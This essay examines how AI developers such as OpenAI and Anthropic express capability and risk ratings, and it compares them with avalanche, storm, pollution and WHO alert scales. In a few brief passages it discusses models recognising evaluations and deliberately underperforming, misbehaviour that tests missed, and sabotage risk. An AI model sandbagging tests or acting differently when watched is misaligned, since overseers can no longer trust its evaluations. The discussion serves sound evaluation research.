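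OpenAI's system card shows how hard it is to establish that a model can break into "many" well-protected systems on its own, which is one way to meet the threshold. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it may have seen the flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

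OpenAI's experts tested Astra on a web browser without offering it any ideas, and it broke in after 29 hours. The experts then realised their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a similar test, Astra took control of an operating system within 12 hours.

Results from an outside tester, the security company Irregular, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The testers' results may differ because they chose different targets or used different amounts of computing power. OpenAI's rating is probably right, since its experts watched the model break into two well-protected products. But readers can't tell from the word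 "Critical" that the rating depends on a judgment about whether two products, plus Irregular's partial successes, count as "many".

The evidence for Astra's biology rating is much weaker. In the system card's summary, OpenAI says that Astra "reaches" High, but in the detailed section it concludes that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" and adds that laboratory studies may change this. One of the three tests on which Astra passed OpenAI's marker for High was a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with a marker of 80 percent. Astra scored 63 percent, but OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90 percent. This is a sensible way to estimate the most a model might be able to do, but it means the rating rests partly on questions that Astra refused to answer.

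So the same document contains a Critical rating based on what OpenAI's experts saw for themselves and a High rating that OpenAI has been unable to rule out. Someone who reads only the ratings would naturally assume they rest on the same kind of evidence.

### Acting before anyone knows

A precautionary rating is one that raters assign because they can't rule out a danger. AI developers have often used one when a model first reached a new level. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, saying it had not determined whether the model exceeded its threshold for weapons but could no longer show that the model was below it. In July 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its first High rating in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI did the same in February 2026 with its first High rating in cybersecurity, for GPT-5.3-Codex.

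This is usually the right decision when the safeguards have a low cost-loss ratio.

If doubt triggers the same safeguards as proof, precaution also removes a company's incentive to avoid finding out whether a threshold has been crossed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe Anthropic's argument that its old rules gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because crossing one would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

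A developer may also gain little by resolving the doubt. Once the safeguards are in place, a conclusive study costs money and changes nothing unless it shows the safeguards were unnecessary. This may be one reason OpenAI still called its biology rating precautionary in September 2026, 14 months after the first such rating.

Outsiders lose the most from this uncertainty. A government deciding whether to pass a law wants to know if a model can help make a weapon, and "we can't tell" is a poor basis for legislation. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that its uncertainty had weakened its case for action by other companies and governments. It had hoped that everyone could agree on the danger each time a model reached a threshold.

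### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic calls this problem the "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the results don't show that the risk is high either, because passing a written test is very different from producing a pathogen in a laboratory.

The obvious next step is a wet-lab trial, in which people do laboratory work with and without a model's help. Anthropic supported a large one and found the results ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such a long trial ends. A six-month trial that began with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 would have ended in August, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

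The research group Active Site ran a trial of this kind in the summer of 2025, giving 153 novices a series of tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. This is only weak reassurance, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the models it used were already old when the results came out in 2026.

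A slow trial can still confirm a high rating for current models, but it can rarely support a low one. If an old model gave novices substantial help, a stronger successor almost certainly would too, unless its safeguards were better. If the old model gave no help, the trial shows little about the successor.

### What a test result is worth

Some arithmetic shows what "cannot rule out" might mean. Suppose that before testing, the developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its model is over a threshold. Its test flags 90 percent of models over the threshold, but also 40 percent of those that aren't. Out of 1,000 such models, the results would be as follows.

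| | Over the threshold | Under the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the model | 270 | 280 | 550 |
| Test doesn't flag it | 30 | 420 | 450 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

If the test flags the model, the chance that it is over the threshold is 270 out of 550, or 49 percent. If the test doesn't flag it, the chance is 30 out of 450, or about 7 percent.

After a positive result, the chance that the model has the capability is about 50 percent, and a developer will correctly say that it can't rule the capability out. A developer that wants to be 95 percent sure before it rules anything out will say the same after a negative result, because the chance is then 7 percent, which is above its limit of 5 percent. "Can't rule out" covers every probability from the developer's own limit up to near certainty, so readers can't interpret it unless they know the limit.

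The starting estimate matters as much as the test. The same positive result would raise a starting estimate of 5 percent only to 11 percent, but would raise one of 60 percent to 77 percent. Two honest companies could therefore get the same score on the same test and hold very different views of the danger, so a developer should publish its starting estimate along with the result.

The zone of ambiguity arises when the test becomes too easy. Suppose it flags 99 percent of models over the threshold and 85 percent of those under it. A positive result then raises the chance that a model is over the threshold from 30 percent to only 33 percent, so the developer learns almost nothing.

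A second, harder test can make a rating much more certain. Suppose the developer follows the original positive result with an expert assessment that catches 80 percent of models over the threshold and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. If the two tests' errors are independent, a second positive result raises the chance that the model is over the threshold from 49 percent to 89 percent, and a negative one lowers it to 18 percent. OpenAI roughly followed this pattern in its two statements about Astra, making the stronger claim after it had more evidence.

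If models can recognise the original test and deliberately do badly, so that it catches only 50 percent of dangerous models instead of 90 percent, the chance that a model with a negative result is over the threshold rises from 7 percent to 26 percent.

### "Very low but not negligible"

Anthropic now also publishes verbal ratings of overall risk. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four areas and rates the danger the company's models pose in each after safeguards.

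| Area | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | Very low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

The table attaches no numbers to these phrases, and the number of levels in the scale is unclear. "Not negligible" seems to mark a half-step up from "very low". Another Anthropic report has a rating that begins "very low, but higher than for" earlier models, which may be a further half-step. Only the fourth rating in the table mentions uncertainty, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic was surer of the others.

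The words also have to cover both likelihood and severity. Anthropic describes the novel weapons as potentially far more damaging than COVID-19. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 20 million people means 20,000 expected deaths a year, while a one-in-a-million chance means 20. Most people would probably call either chance "low".

Anthropic's first attempt was clearer in one way, because it stated confidence separately from risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk, with moderate confidence. But it still explained the rating in words that readers have to interpret. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes its explanation that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe,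 which leaves readers to work out what "significant" means.

METR's later reviews show how a rating can be right while the evidence for it is weak. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR disagreed mainly about how much Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour could detect, because the model might have known it was being tested. METR had also seen some minor misbehaviour that those tests missed.

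METR was more critical of the rating for automated research. Most of Anthropic's tests in this area had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as below 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 percent, or letting people write in any number.

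Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also noted that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could bias the results towards lower risk, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure.

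METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had run its own tests of the model and because, after months of public use, no one had reported that the model had automated an important field of research. Based on Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It graded the reasoning, the information and the conclusion separately, so readers can see that it accepted the conclusion but faulted the argument. Anthropic could rate its own claims in the same way.

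### When the rating moves but the danger may not have

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the successor to its sabotage category, from very low to low. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's arguments supported "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Most readers would instead take the change to mean that the models had become more dangerous. Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating and doubts several of the arguments for the lower one.

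Anthropic had good reason to be less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models. But if a rating can rise either because the danger grew or because the tests stopped detecting improvements, a reader who sees it rise doesn't know whether to ask for better safeguards or better tests.

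Another of February's ratings rested on a mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic afterwards raised February's rating for chemical and biological weapons from very low to low. Testing the model could not have revealed the error, because the company was mistaken about its own safeguards. A rating of residual risk should therefore be given with less confidence than a rating of capability, unless someone has checked that the safeguards are running.

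### Ways to publish the doubt

One remedy is a separate confidence rating. The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. Avalanche Canada has published a confidence rating with its forecasts, along with a short reason. But readers confuse "low confidence" with "low probability". American intelligence agencies prohibit putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. AI developers could avoid the confusion by naming the kind of evidence instead, with "demonstrated" for a capability that testers saw and "not ruled out" for one they didn't see.

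A developer could also state a probability range, such as a 40 to 60 percent chance that the model is over the threshold. This gives readers the most information, and a hospital and a regulator with different stakes could each decide when to act. However, the figure would be partly guesswork, which the developer can acknowledge by giving a wide range. A developer under pressure could also skew the figure. That is a reason to have outsiders make their own estimates, though the same problem applies just as much to a verbal rating.

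When testers don't know which level applies, they can use a status of "not yet determined". The US Geological Survey lists some volcanoes as "unassigned" because it has too few instruments on them to show that they are quiet. If it listed them as normal, people would assume they were safe when there was too little data to tell. OpenAI's reports have no equivalent status, so a rating below High may hide a dispute among the testers. A company could leave a difficult model undetermined forever, so the status should trigger the safeguards of the higher level and come with a deadline. OpenAI's announcement on August 7 worked much like this, though without the deadline, and the company settled the question in 25 days.

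An expiry date would help with ratings that testers have settled. It matters most for low ratings, because users keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities and safeguards can fail unnoticed. Anthropic's plan to publish a Risk Report every three to six months has a similar effect. An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, but it can't replace the other remedies because it doesn't show how sure the raters are today.

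The evidence label and the date cost almost nothing, and every rating should have them. A probability range is worth adding when the developer can explain where it came from. Astra's ratings could have looked like this:

| Rating | What OpenAI announced | A fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, August 7 | Cannot rule out Critical | Not yet determined: High or Critical. Treated as Critical. Decision due by September 7 |
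| Cybersecurity, September 3 | Critical | Critical, demonstrated on a browser and an operating system. An outside tester saw no success against fully hardened targets |
| Biology and chemistry, September 3 | High | High, not ruled out. Review after the next laboratory study, or by March 2027 at the latest |

Apart from the deadlines, everything in the last column comes from what OpenAI published at the time.

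## Keeping readers from seeing only safe and dangerous

A rating can be accurate and state its uncertainty clearly, yet still fail if readers reduce the scale to "safe" and "dangerous". They may do this because they have only one decision to make, because they can't tell which of two labels is worse, or because they have heard many warnings and seen no harm. A designer can fix confusing labels and warnings that readers have learned to ignore, but readers with only one decision to make are using the scale properly.

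### Five levels on a ski trip

Some of the best evidence on how people use a graded scale comes from *A user perspective on the avalanche danger scale* (Morgan, Haegeli and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 3,195 people in Canada and the United States who ski, snowmobile or climb in the backcountry. Most had some avalanche training, so they probably knew the scale better than the average backcountry visitor.

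Respondents placed each of the five levels on a slider from 0 to 100. About 65 percent spaced the levels roughly evenly, and only 7 percent left wider spaces between the higher levels. Researchers who have tried to measure the danger estimate that each level is two to four times as dangerous as the one below it, which would make the top level 16 to 256 times as dangerous as the bottom one. The sliders may explain part of this difference. They moved in steps of 2, so someone who believed in fourfold increases and put the top level at 100 could not have placed the bottom one at 0.4. But the sliders could easily show the danger doubling at each level, and few respondents placed them that way.

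The mistake seems to have done little harm, because how people viewed the steps had no obvious connection with how they planned trips. Ninety percent of respondents used the scale in one of the four most common ways.

| Share of people | Go mainly by the rating | Study the detailed forecast | Stay home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | Low | Moderate, considerable | High, extreme |
| 28% | Low, moderate | Considerable | High, extreme |
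| 17% | Low, moderate | Considerable, high | Extreme |
| 14% | Never | At every level | About half do at extreme |

The people in the first three rows turn five levels into three, but they divide the scale in different places, so every boundary changes what somebody does. If the avalanche services kept only the boundary between considerable and high, many people could still tell when to stay home, but the 17 percent who stop only at extreme would lose their cut-off. Similarly, the developer, hospital and regulator in the earlier cost-loss example each had one cut-off, and together they needed four levels.

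Across the whole survey, 62 percent of respondents stayed home at both high and extreme, as the travel advice instructs. In the City and Borough of Juneau's *North American Public Avalanche Danger Scale*, travel in avalanche terrain is "not recommended" at high, and people should avoid all avalanche terrain at extreme. Someone deciding whether to ski there therefore gets the same advice at both levels.

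Morgan and colleagues see a case for dropping "extreme". Avalanche Canada used it in 0.1 percent of its ratings from 2010 to 2019, and the beginners who depend most on the rating tend to stay home at "high" anyway. With four levels, "considerable" would also move into the upper half of the scale, where people might take it more seriously. However, about 29 percent of respondents stay home at "extreme" but not at "high". They tend to be experienced, so forecasters could probably reach them through the text of the bulletin. The change makes sense for a scale meant for skiers, but less so in Europe, where officials also use the scale to warn villages and road managers, who may need to take extra steps at the top level.

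### Words in the wrong order

The US Storm Prediction Center's five risk categories are, from lowest to highest, marginal, slight, enhanced, moderate and high. For *Colorful Language*, Ernst, Ripberger and colleagues asked 3,006 American adults in 2019 to put these words in order of risk. Only 6.8 percent gave the official order, compared with the 0.8 percent expected from guessing. The most common answer swapped marginal with slight and enhanced with moderate.

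The Storm Prediction Center created the problem in 2014, when it split the old "slight" category in two. Forecasters meant to call the upper half "enhanced slight" but shortened it to "enhanced", which sounds worse than "moderate", the next level up. They couldn't easily rename "moderate" and "high" because emergency managers had built their plans around those names.

Krocak, Ripberger and colleagues tested some possible fixes in *Exploring the Differences in SPC Convective Outlook Interpretation*. They randomly divided 3,000 adults into 15 groups and showed each group one tornado forecast for the coming Saturday. Participants then rated their concern from 0 to 100. The table gives each group's median rating.

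| What people saw | Level 2 (slight) | Level 3 (enhanced) | Level 4 (moderate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| "Level 2 of 5", and so on | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Word and level number | 50 | 75 | 55 |
| Chance of 5, 15 or 30 percent | 20 | 37.5 | 50 |
| Word and chance | 20 | 50 | 45 |

When the scale used only words, the second-highest level worried people no more than the second-lowest. Level numbers corrected the order only when they replaced the words. Wintle's experiment showed that numbers in brackets help people interpret vague terms such as "likely", but they seem to help much less when the word itself is misleading.

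The Storm Prediction Center has kept the names of its risk categories. FOX Weather's *NOAA's Storm Prediction Center debuts revamp to severe weather outlooks this season* (2026) reports that in March forecasters added separate groups for storm intensity and left the five categories in place. A level is harder to rename once people have built plans around it, so AI developers have good reason to test their labels early.

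### Yellow, amber and red

British evidence suggests that people may take similar precautions under yellow and amber warnings. *Preparing for Doris* (Taylor, Kause and Summers, 2019) surveyed 552 people in England and Wales after a severe winter storm in 2017. Those in amber areas rated their concern at 57 out of 100, against 46 in yellow areas. But after allowing for other differences between people, the researchers found that those in amber areas were no more likely to have taken precautions or to say they would next time.

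The survey counted action only as yes or no, so it treated someone who shopped early the same as someone who cancelled a journey. In a later experiment, Taylor, Summers and colleagues (2023) asked people in London and Yorkshire to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to take each of seven precautions (*The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response*). Among the 184 who saw only a colour, the average rating rose from 2.8 at yellow to 3.2 at amber and 3.7 at red.

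This is good evidence that people can use three levels, but it doesn't prove that they do. Respondents reported only what they intended to do, and everyone saw all three colours, which may have prompted them to answer differently for each. The order was also unclear to some people. About a quarter were more worried by yellow than by amber, and 12 percent were more worried by yellow than by red.

Drivers appear harder to persuade. The AA, a British motoring organisation, found that 35 percent would change their plans because of high fuel costs and 48 percent because of severe roadworks, and that both mattered more than an amber warning. Yet people's actual journeys change. Dacre, McCloy and Alon (2026), in *Do the public take action when a severe snow warning is issued?*, used mobile phone data to study more than 100 million road trips during snow warnings on one day in January 2019. In southwest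 England and south Wales, long trips fell by 14 percent and short ones rose by 5 percent, so some people evidently chose something between staying home and carrying on as usual. Travel to work fell by 20 percent across the country, including outside the warning areas, so many people may have heard about a warning without noticing where it applied.

### Just above and just below the cut-off

Air-quality alerts allow a cleaner test because officials issue them when pollution crosses a fixed threshold. Air just below the threshold is practically as dirty as air just above it, so a sudden change in behaviour at that point almost certainly comes from the alert.

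In Los Angeles, smog alerts reduced attendance at the zoo and at a hilltop observatory. In Sydney, alerts cut cycling by 14 to 35 percent. In Atlanta, older people and exercisers used a large park less on alert days, but drivers drove as much as before, even though the city wanted them to pollute less. People seem more willing to act when the alert protects them personally.

Alerts can also improve health. In *Bounds Benefits and Bad Air Welfare Impacts of Pollution Alerts*, Anderson, Hyun and Lee found that South Korea's pollution alerts reduced spending on young people's respiratory illness by 30 percent and on adults' cardiovascular illness by 23 percent. They estimated that the system's benefits were at least seven times its cost.

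These studies show that a label can change what people do even when the danger has barely changed. They also show the weakness of a single cut-off, since people who breathe almost the same air the day before an alert get no benefit from it. But most compare one alert with no alert, so they can't show whether the same people would respond to three or four levels.

### Warnings with nothing after them

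People may also stop responding because earlier warnings came to nothing. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more casualties in places with higher false-alarm rates. An increase of one standard deviation in the rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. This is consistent with people learning to ignore warnings, although the study didn't observe what anyone did. But when Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996, they found that a false alarm in the first had little influence on who evacuated for the second.

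The smog alerts in Los Angeles suggest that responses can fade even when people have no particular reason to disbelieve a warning. When officials issued alerts two days in a row, most of the drop in zoo attendance had disappeared by the second day. Visitors were probably willing to put off a trip once but not twice.

An AI model's risk rating rarely goes down, so a level may stay in force for years. A hospital can bring in extra security staff for a weekend, but not for as long as a dangerous model exists. The precautions recommended at a long-lasting level should therefore be ones readers can keep up, such as installing security updates faster.

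### The WHO's yes-or-no alarm

Some scales give readers only two levels. Until September 2025, the World Health Organization could either declare an international emergency or not. Its advisory committee on the new coronavirus met on January 22 and 23, 2020, and split over whether to recommend declaring one. Members who thought it was too early had no milder warning to recommend, and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. WHO declared the emergency on January 30, when it knew of fewer than 100 cases outside China.

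Many governments did little after WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency in January 2020. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the handling of the outbreak, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency about a week earlier and that too many countries had spent February waiting to see what would happen. Many acted only after March 11, when WHO's Director-General called the outbreak a pandemic, a word with no legal force under the health regulations. The official status also didn't indicate scale. Until May 2023, COVID-19 had the same status as polio, which WHO had declared an emergency in 2014.

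In 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, a WHO review committee proposed a middle level called an "international public health alert". The committee that reviewed the regulations after COVID-19 doubted that a formal middle level would help, and suggested that WHO publish a notice with advice when an event was serious but not yet an emergency. In 2022 the United States also proposed an intermediate alert.

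In June 2024, member states adopted amendments that left out the middle level and added one at the top, the "pandemic emergency". This is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also require rapid international action involving whole governments and societies.

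The new level addresses the complaint that governments didn't take the January alarm seriously. It doesn't help a committee that considers an outbreak serious but not yet an emergency. OpenAI's safety advisers have much the same problem when a model falls just short of High, because the scale has no name for that level of risk.

It is also unclear how much the new level will change what governments do, because the amended regulations attach few separate duties to it. The Pandemic Agreement, which countries adopted in May 2025, would give the level more practical effect. During a pandemic emergency, participating drug makers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 percent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they were producing. This depends on an annex that countries still had to negotiate when they adopted the agreement.

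### How "High" and "Critical" come across

When OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating in September 2026, it explained in the same paragraph what the model could do. Specialists seem to have understood the rating. PyTorchKR's *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026), an article on a forum for Korean software developers, treated it as a grade rather than a boast about performance. It noted that earlier models had reached only High and explained what Critical requires of OpenAI. But software developers have reasons to read closely, so their understanding is weak evidence of how a nurse or a legislator would understand the word.

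The labels could mislead. "High" is the top level of the American storm outlook, and most people in Ernst's survey also ranked it highest, but at OpenAI it is the lower of two named levels. Google uses "critical" for a capability that could lead to severe harm, which is closer to OpenAI's definition of High. Someone who reads that a Google model has reached a critical level might think it is as dangerous as Astra. The order of the levels is clear enough within each company's framework, but the public will mostly see the words in headlines about several companies.

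A few months without a disaster are weak evidence that "Critical" means little, but readers may also draw that conclusion if nothing terrible happens while Astra is on sale. Suppose a reader thinks a Critical rating is equally likely to mean a 10 percent or a 0.1 percent yearly chance of disaster. After three months without a disaster, the reader should still give the 10 percent figure a 49 percent chance of being right. Even ten years without one would lower that only to 26 percent.

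A quiet period reflects OpenAI's safeguards as well as the model's abilities, but the rating describes only the abilities. That is another reason to publish the rating and the safeguards together, as in "Critical capability, released with restrictions", so that people don't think the release means the rating was wrong.

Most experiments on AI labels have not tested graded levels of risk, so for now the weather studies are a better guide to whether people can tell High from Critical. In 2025 Edyta Bogucka and colleagues instead tested an Impact Assessment Card, a short summary of an AI system's risks and benefits. They gave 235 people, including AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public, either the card or a full report, and asked them to write an email for or against the system. People with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. Ziv Epstein and colleagues studied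 labels without levels, asking about 5,000 people in five countries how they understood terms such as "AI generated" on pictures and videos.

### A test for designers

A designer can test whether readers distinguish the levels by showing each level to a different, randomly chosen group and asking people what they would do. Each person should see only one level, as in Krocak's experiment, because people who see the whole scale can work out the answer they are supposed to give. They should see the rating where they normally would, in a headline or a notice from a supplier. The question should ask for specific actions, because a yes-or-no question would hide the differences that Taylor's second study found.

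In an invented test, 600 hospital security managers each see one cybersecurity rating for a new AI model, with 200 in each group.

| Rating shown | No change | Install updates faster | Also bring in extra staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below High | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| High | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Critical | 20% | 35% | 45% |

The designer then computes the mutual information between level and action, which measures how much the rating helps predict what a manager will do. A manager's choice carries 1.57 bits of uncertainty without the rating and an average of 1.31 bits with it, so the scale supplies 0.26 bits of information.

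Merging High and Critical leaves the figure at 0.26 to two decimal places. For these managers, the scale has only two levels. The small differences between the two rows are no larger than chance would produce, since groups of 200 can reliably reveal only gaps of about 14 percentage points or more.

The designer's next step depends on whether managers should respond differently to the two ratings. If faster updates are enough for both, managers have only one decision to make and the designer can leave the labels alone. If Critical calls for extra staff, the designer should reword the notice, for example by adding a line of advice to each rating, and test it on new groups.

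| Rating shown with advice | No change | Install updates faster | Also bring in extra staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below High | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| High | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Critical | 10% | 20% | 70% |

The mutual information rises to 0.55 bits, and merging the top two levels would now lose a good deal of it.

Mutual information doesn't depend on the order of the levels, so the designer also has to check that higher levels lead to stronger responses. The designer should run the test separately for each kind of reader, because hospitals may treat two levels alike while regulators don't. Two levels should be merged only if no important group distinguishes between them or needs to.

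The answers will still only show what people intend to do. After a real rating, the designer could compare how quickly hospitals installed updates in the weeks before and after it.

### What to put beside a level

Listing an action beside each level is probably the best remedy for the effort involved. The Met Office's *When and why do we issue warnings* recommends that people check the forecast details and consider some precautions at yellow, and change plans that the weather could affect at amber. Morgan and colleagues suspect that similar advice on the avalanche scale explains why skiers who misunderstood the steps between levels still made sensible plans.

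Advice for an AI cybersecurity rating might look like this:

| Rating | Hospital security team | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Below High | Install updates on the usual schedule | No change |
| High | Install serious security updates within a week | Turn on automatic updates |
| Critical | Install them within two days, and practise working without computers | No further change |

This table gives the public one cut-off and the hospital two, so it isn't a problem if most people treat High and Critical alike. A government cybersecurity agency would be a better author than the developer because it knows more about hospitals and has no product to sell.

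A further step is to publish separate messages for experts and the public, as Britain does for heat. UKHSA (2026), the country's health security agency, issues alerts mainly for health and social care services, starting at yellow, when staff need to look after the most vulnerable people. The Met Office's extreme heat warnings for the public start at amber, so most people don't receive warnings that require no action from them. Separate scales should have separate names, though. The two British bodies use the same colours and can reach amber at different times, so a care-home manager who follows both may wonder which is right.

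Developers can also publish the scores behind a level, since people use such details when they get them. In Taylor's 2023 experiment, some participants learned whether an amber warning meant a likely storm with moderate effects or an unlikely one with severe effects. Those who got this information as text reported an average concern of 51 for the likely storm and 46 for the unlikely one, compared with 54 among people who saw only the colour. Knowing that a severe storm was unlikely therefore made people less worried. That may be reasonable, but it could also lead them to ignore a rare disaster worth preparing for. Leeds University Business School therefore recommends that such warnings include concrete instructions, such as to keep checking for updates.

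Scores help some readers more than others. When Krocak and colleagues showed people words for storm risk with percentages, those who were good with numbers became steadily more worried from level 2 to level 4. Those who were less good with numbers were equally worried by "enhanced" and "moderate", although the stated chance was twice as high for "moderate". An AI developer should therefore put the action before the scores and choose scores that need little explanation. Most people can learn something from how many realistic hacking challenges a model solved compared with its predecessor, but a percentage on ExploitBench means nothing to readers who don't know the test.

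## Assigning and changing ratings consistently

A well-defined level can still mislead if raters apply it inconsistently. Two raters may interpret the same definition differently, one may have a reason to prefer a particular level, or a company may reword the definition between ratings. Readers see only the level, so they mistake the resulting differences for differences in risk.

### Neighbours who disagree

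About 30 avalanche centres in the Alps use the same five-level scale. In *Spatial consistency and bias in avalanche forecasts*, Techel, Mitterer and colleagues (2018) used the borders between the centres' territories to test how consistently the centres apply the scale. They compared the highest danger levels forecast for neighbouring warning regions on 477 days over four winters.

The levels matched about 90 percent of the time when one centre covered both regions, but only about 60 percent when the regions belonged to different centres.

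Some of this gap probably reflects real differences in danger, because Alpine borders often follow high ridges and the snow can differ from one side to the other. The 90 percent figure may also be inflated, since a forecaster who rates two regions in one morning can easily give them the same level out of habit. But several centres consistently used higher or lower levels than their neighbours, and the differences were largest for the top two levels. A skier who crosses a border and sees the level drop from 4 to 3 may therefore be in the same danger, rated by a different forecaster.

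Techel and colleagues also found that the size of warning regions affected the results. If forecasters give each region the level of its most dangerous part, a large region will get high levels more often than a small one with similar snow. AI developers face the same choice when they rate models in groups. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it will probably analyse similar models together, so readers need to know whether a group's rating describes its most dangerous member or a typical one.

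One remedy is to have the same rater cover both sides of a border. The avalanche services of Tyrol in Austria and of South Tyrol and Trentino in Italy have published a joint forecast since December 2018.

### Definitions that leave cases open

The EU's AI Act puts heavier duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business systems under the draft law. It found that 18 percent were high-risk and 42 percent were not, but it couldn't tell for the other 40 percent, so the high-risk share of the sample could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent. The European Commission had expected 5 to 15 percent across the market.

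The study shows how much raters could disagree, though it didn't measure how often they do. If two companies classified the clear cases identically and each tossed a coin for every unclear one, they would agree on 80 percent of the systems. In practice, companies would probably favor the classification that requires less paperwork. The final Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by February 2026 with practical examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk, but the Commission missed the deadline.

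OpenAI's High threshold in biology, "meaningful" help for novices, also leaves room for raters to disagree. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that this could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. If a trial found that a model enabled 2 percent, one rater might place it below High because nearly everyone failed, while another might rate it High because 2 percent of 10,000 people who tried would be 200 successes.

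Outsiders can't easily tell which reading OpenAI uses. METR (2025) reviewed the company's tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to publish, and asked for clear criteria for High. An earlier model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests without getting a High rating, so the fourth test, ProtocolQA, seemed especially important. OpenAI replied that it uses "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them.

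There is a good case for using judgment instead of fixed scores. Scores on an early version of ProtocolQA overstated what models could do, and a company that followed them mechanically might have assigned the wrong level. A rater who uses judgment can still publish the scores that would normally lead to High and explain any departure from them. Otherwise, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether two models with the same results would get the same rating.

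### Pressure on the rater

In a 2009 memoir, Tom Ridge, the first US secretary of homeland security, described an argument over whether to raise the terrorism threat level. On October 29, 2004, four days before the presidential election, a new video from Osama bin Laden appeared on television. According to Ridge, Attorney General John Ashcroft strongly urged raising the level that weekend, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld agreed. Nobody in Ridge's department supported the idea, and Ridge wrote that he had wondered whether it was "about security or politics". The national level stayed at yellow.

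Other officials rejected the suggestion. Frances Townsend, President Bush's homeland security adviser, said politics had played no part in the discussion. Rumsfeld's spokesman called the story nonsense and said it was reasonable to discuss the level after such a video. Ridge then softened his account, saying nobody had pressured him and he wasn't accusing his colleagues of trying to help Bush.

This is weak evidence that anyone tried to manipulate the level. It better illustrates the problem with having no published criteria, since even a cabinet member couldn't tell a security argument from a political one.

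Bush stood to gain from terror warnings. The sociologist Robb Willer compared government warnings with Gallup polls from 2001 to 2004 and found that the president's approval rose by an average of 2.75 percentage points in the week after a warning. Willer's results on how long the effect lasted were mixed, and the effect of a warning is hard to separate from that of the news that prompted it. Brigitte Nacos and colleagues found that American television networks covered increases in the threat level much more prominently than decreases, so few voters would notice or reward an official who took the risk of lowering it.

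Britain reduces this problem by having the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, a group of intelligence analysts, set the level independently of ministers.

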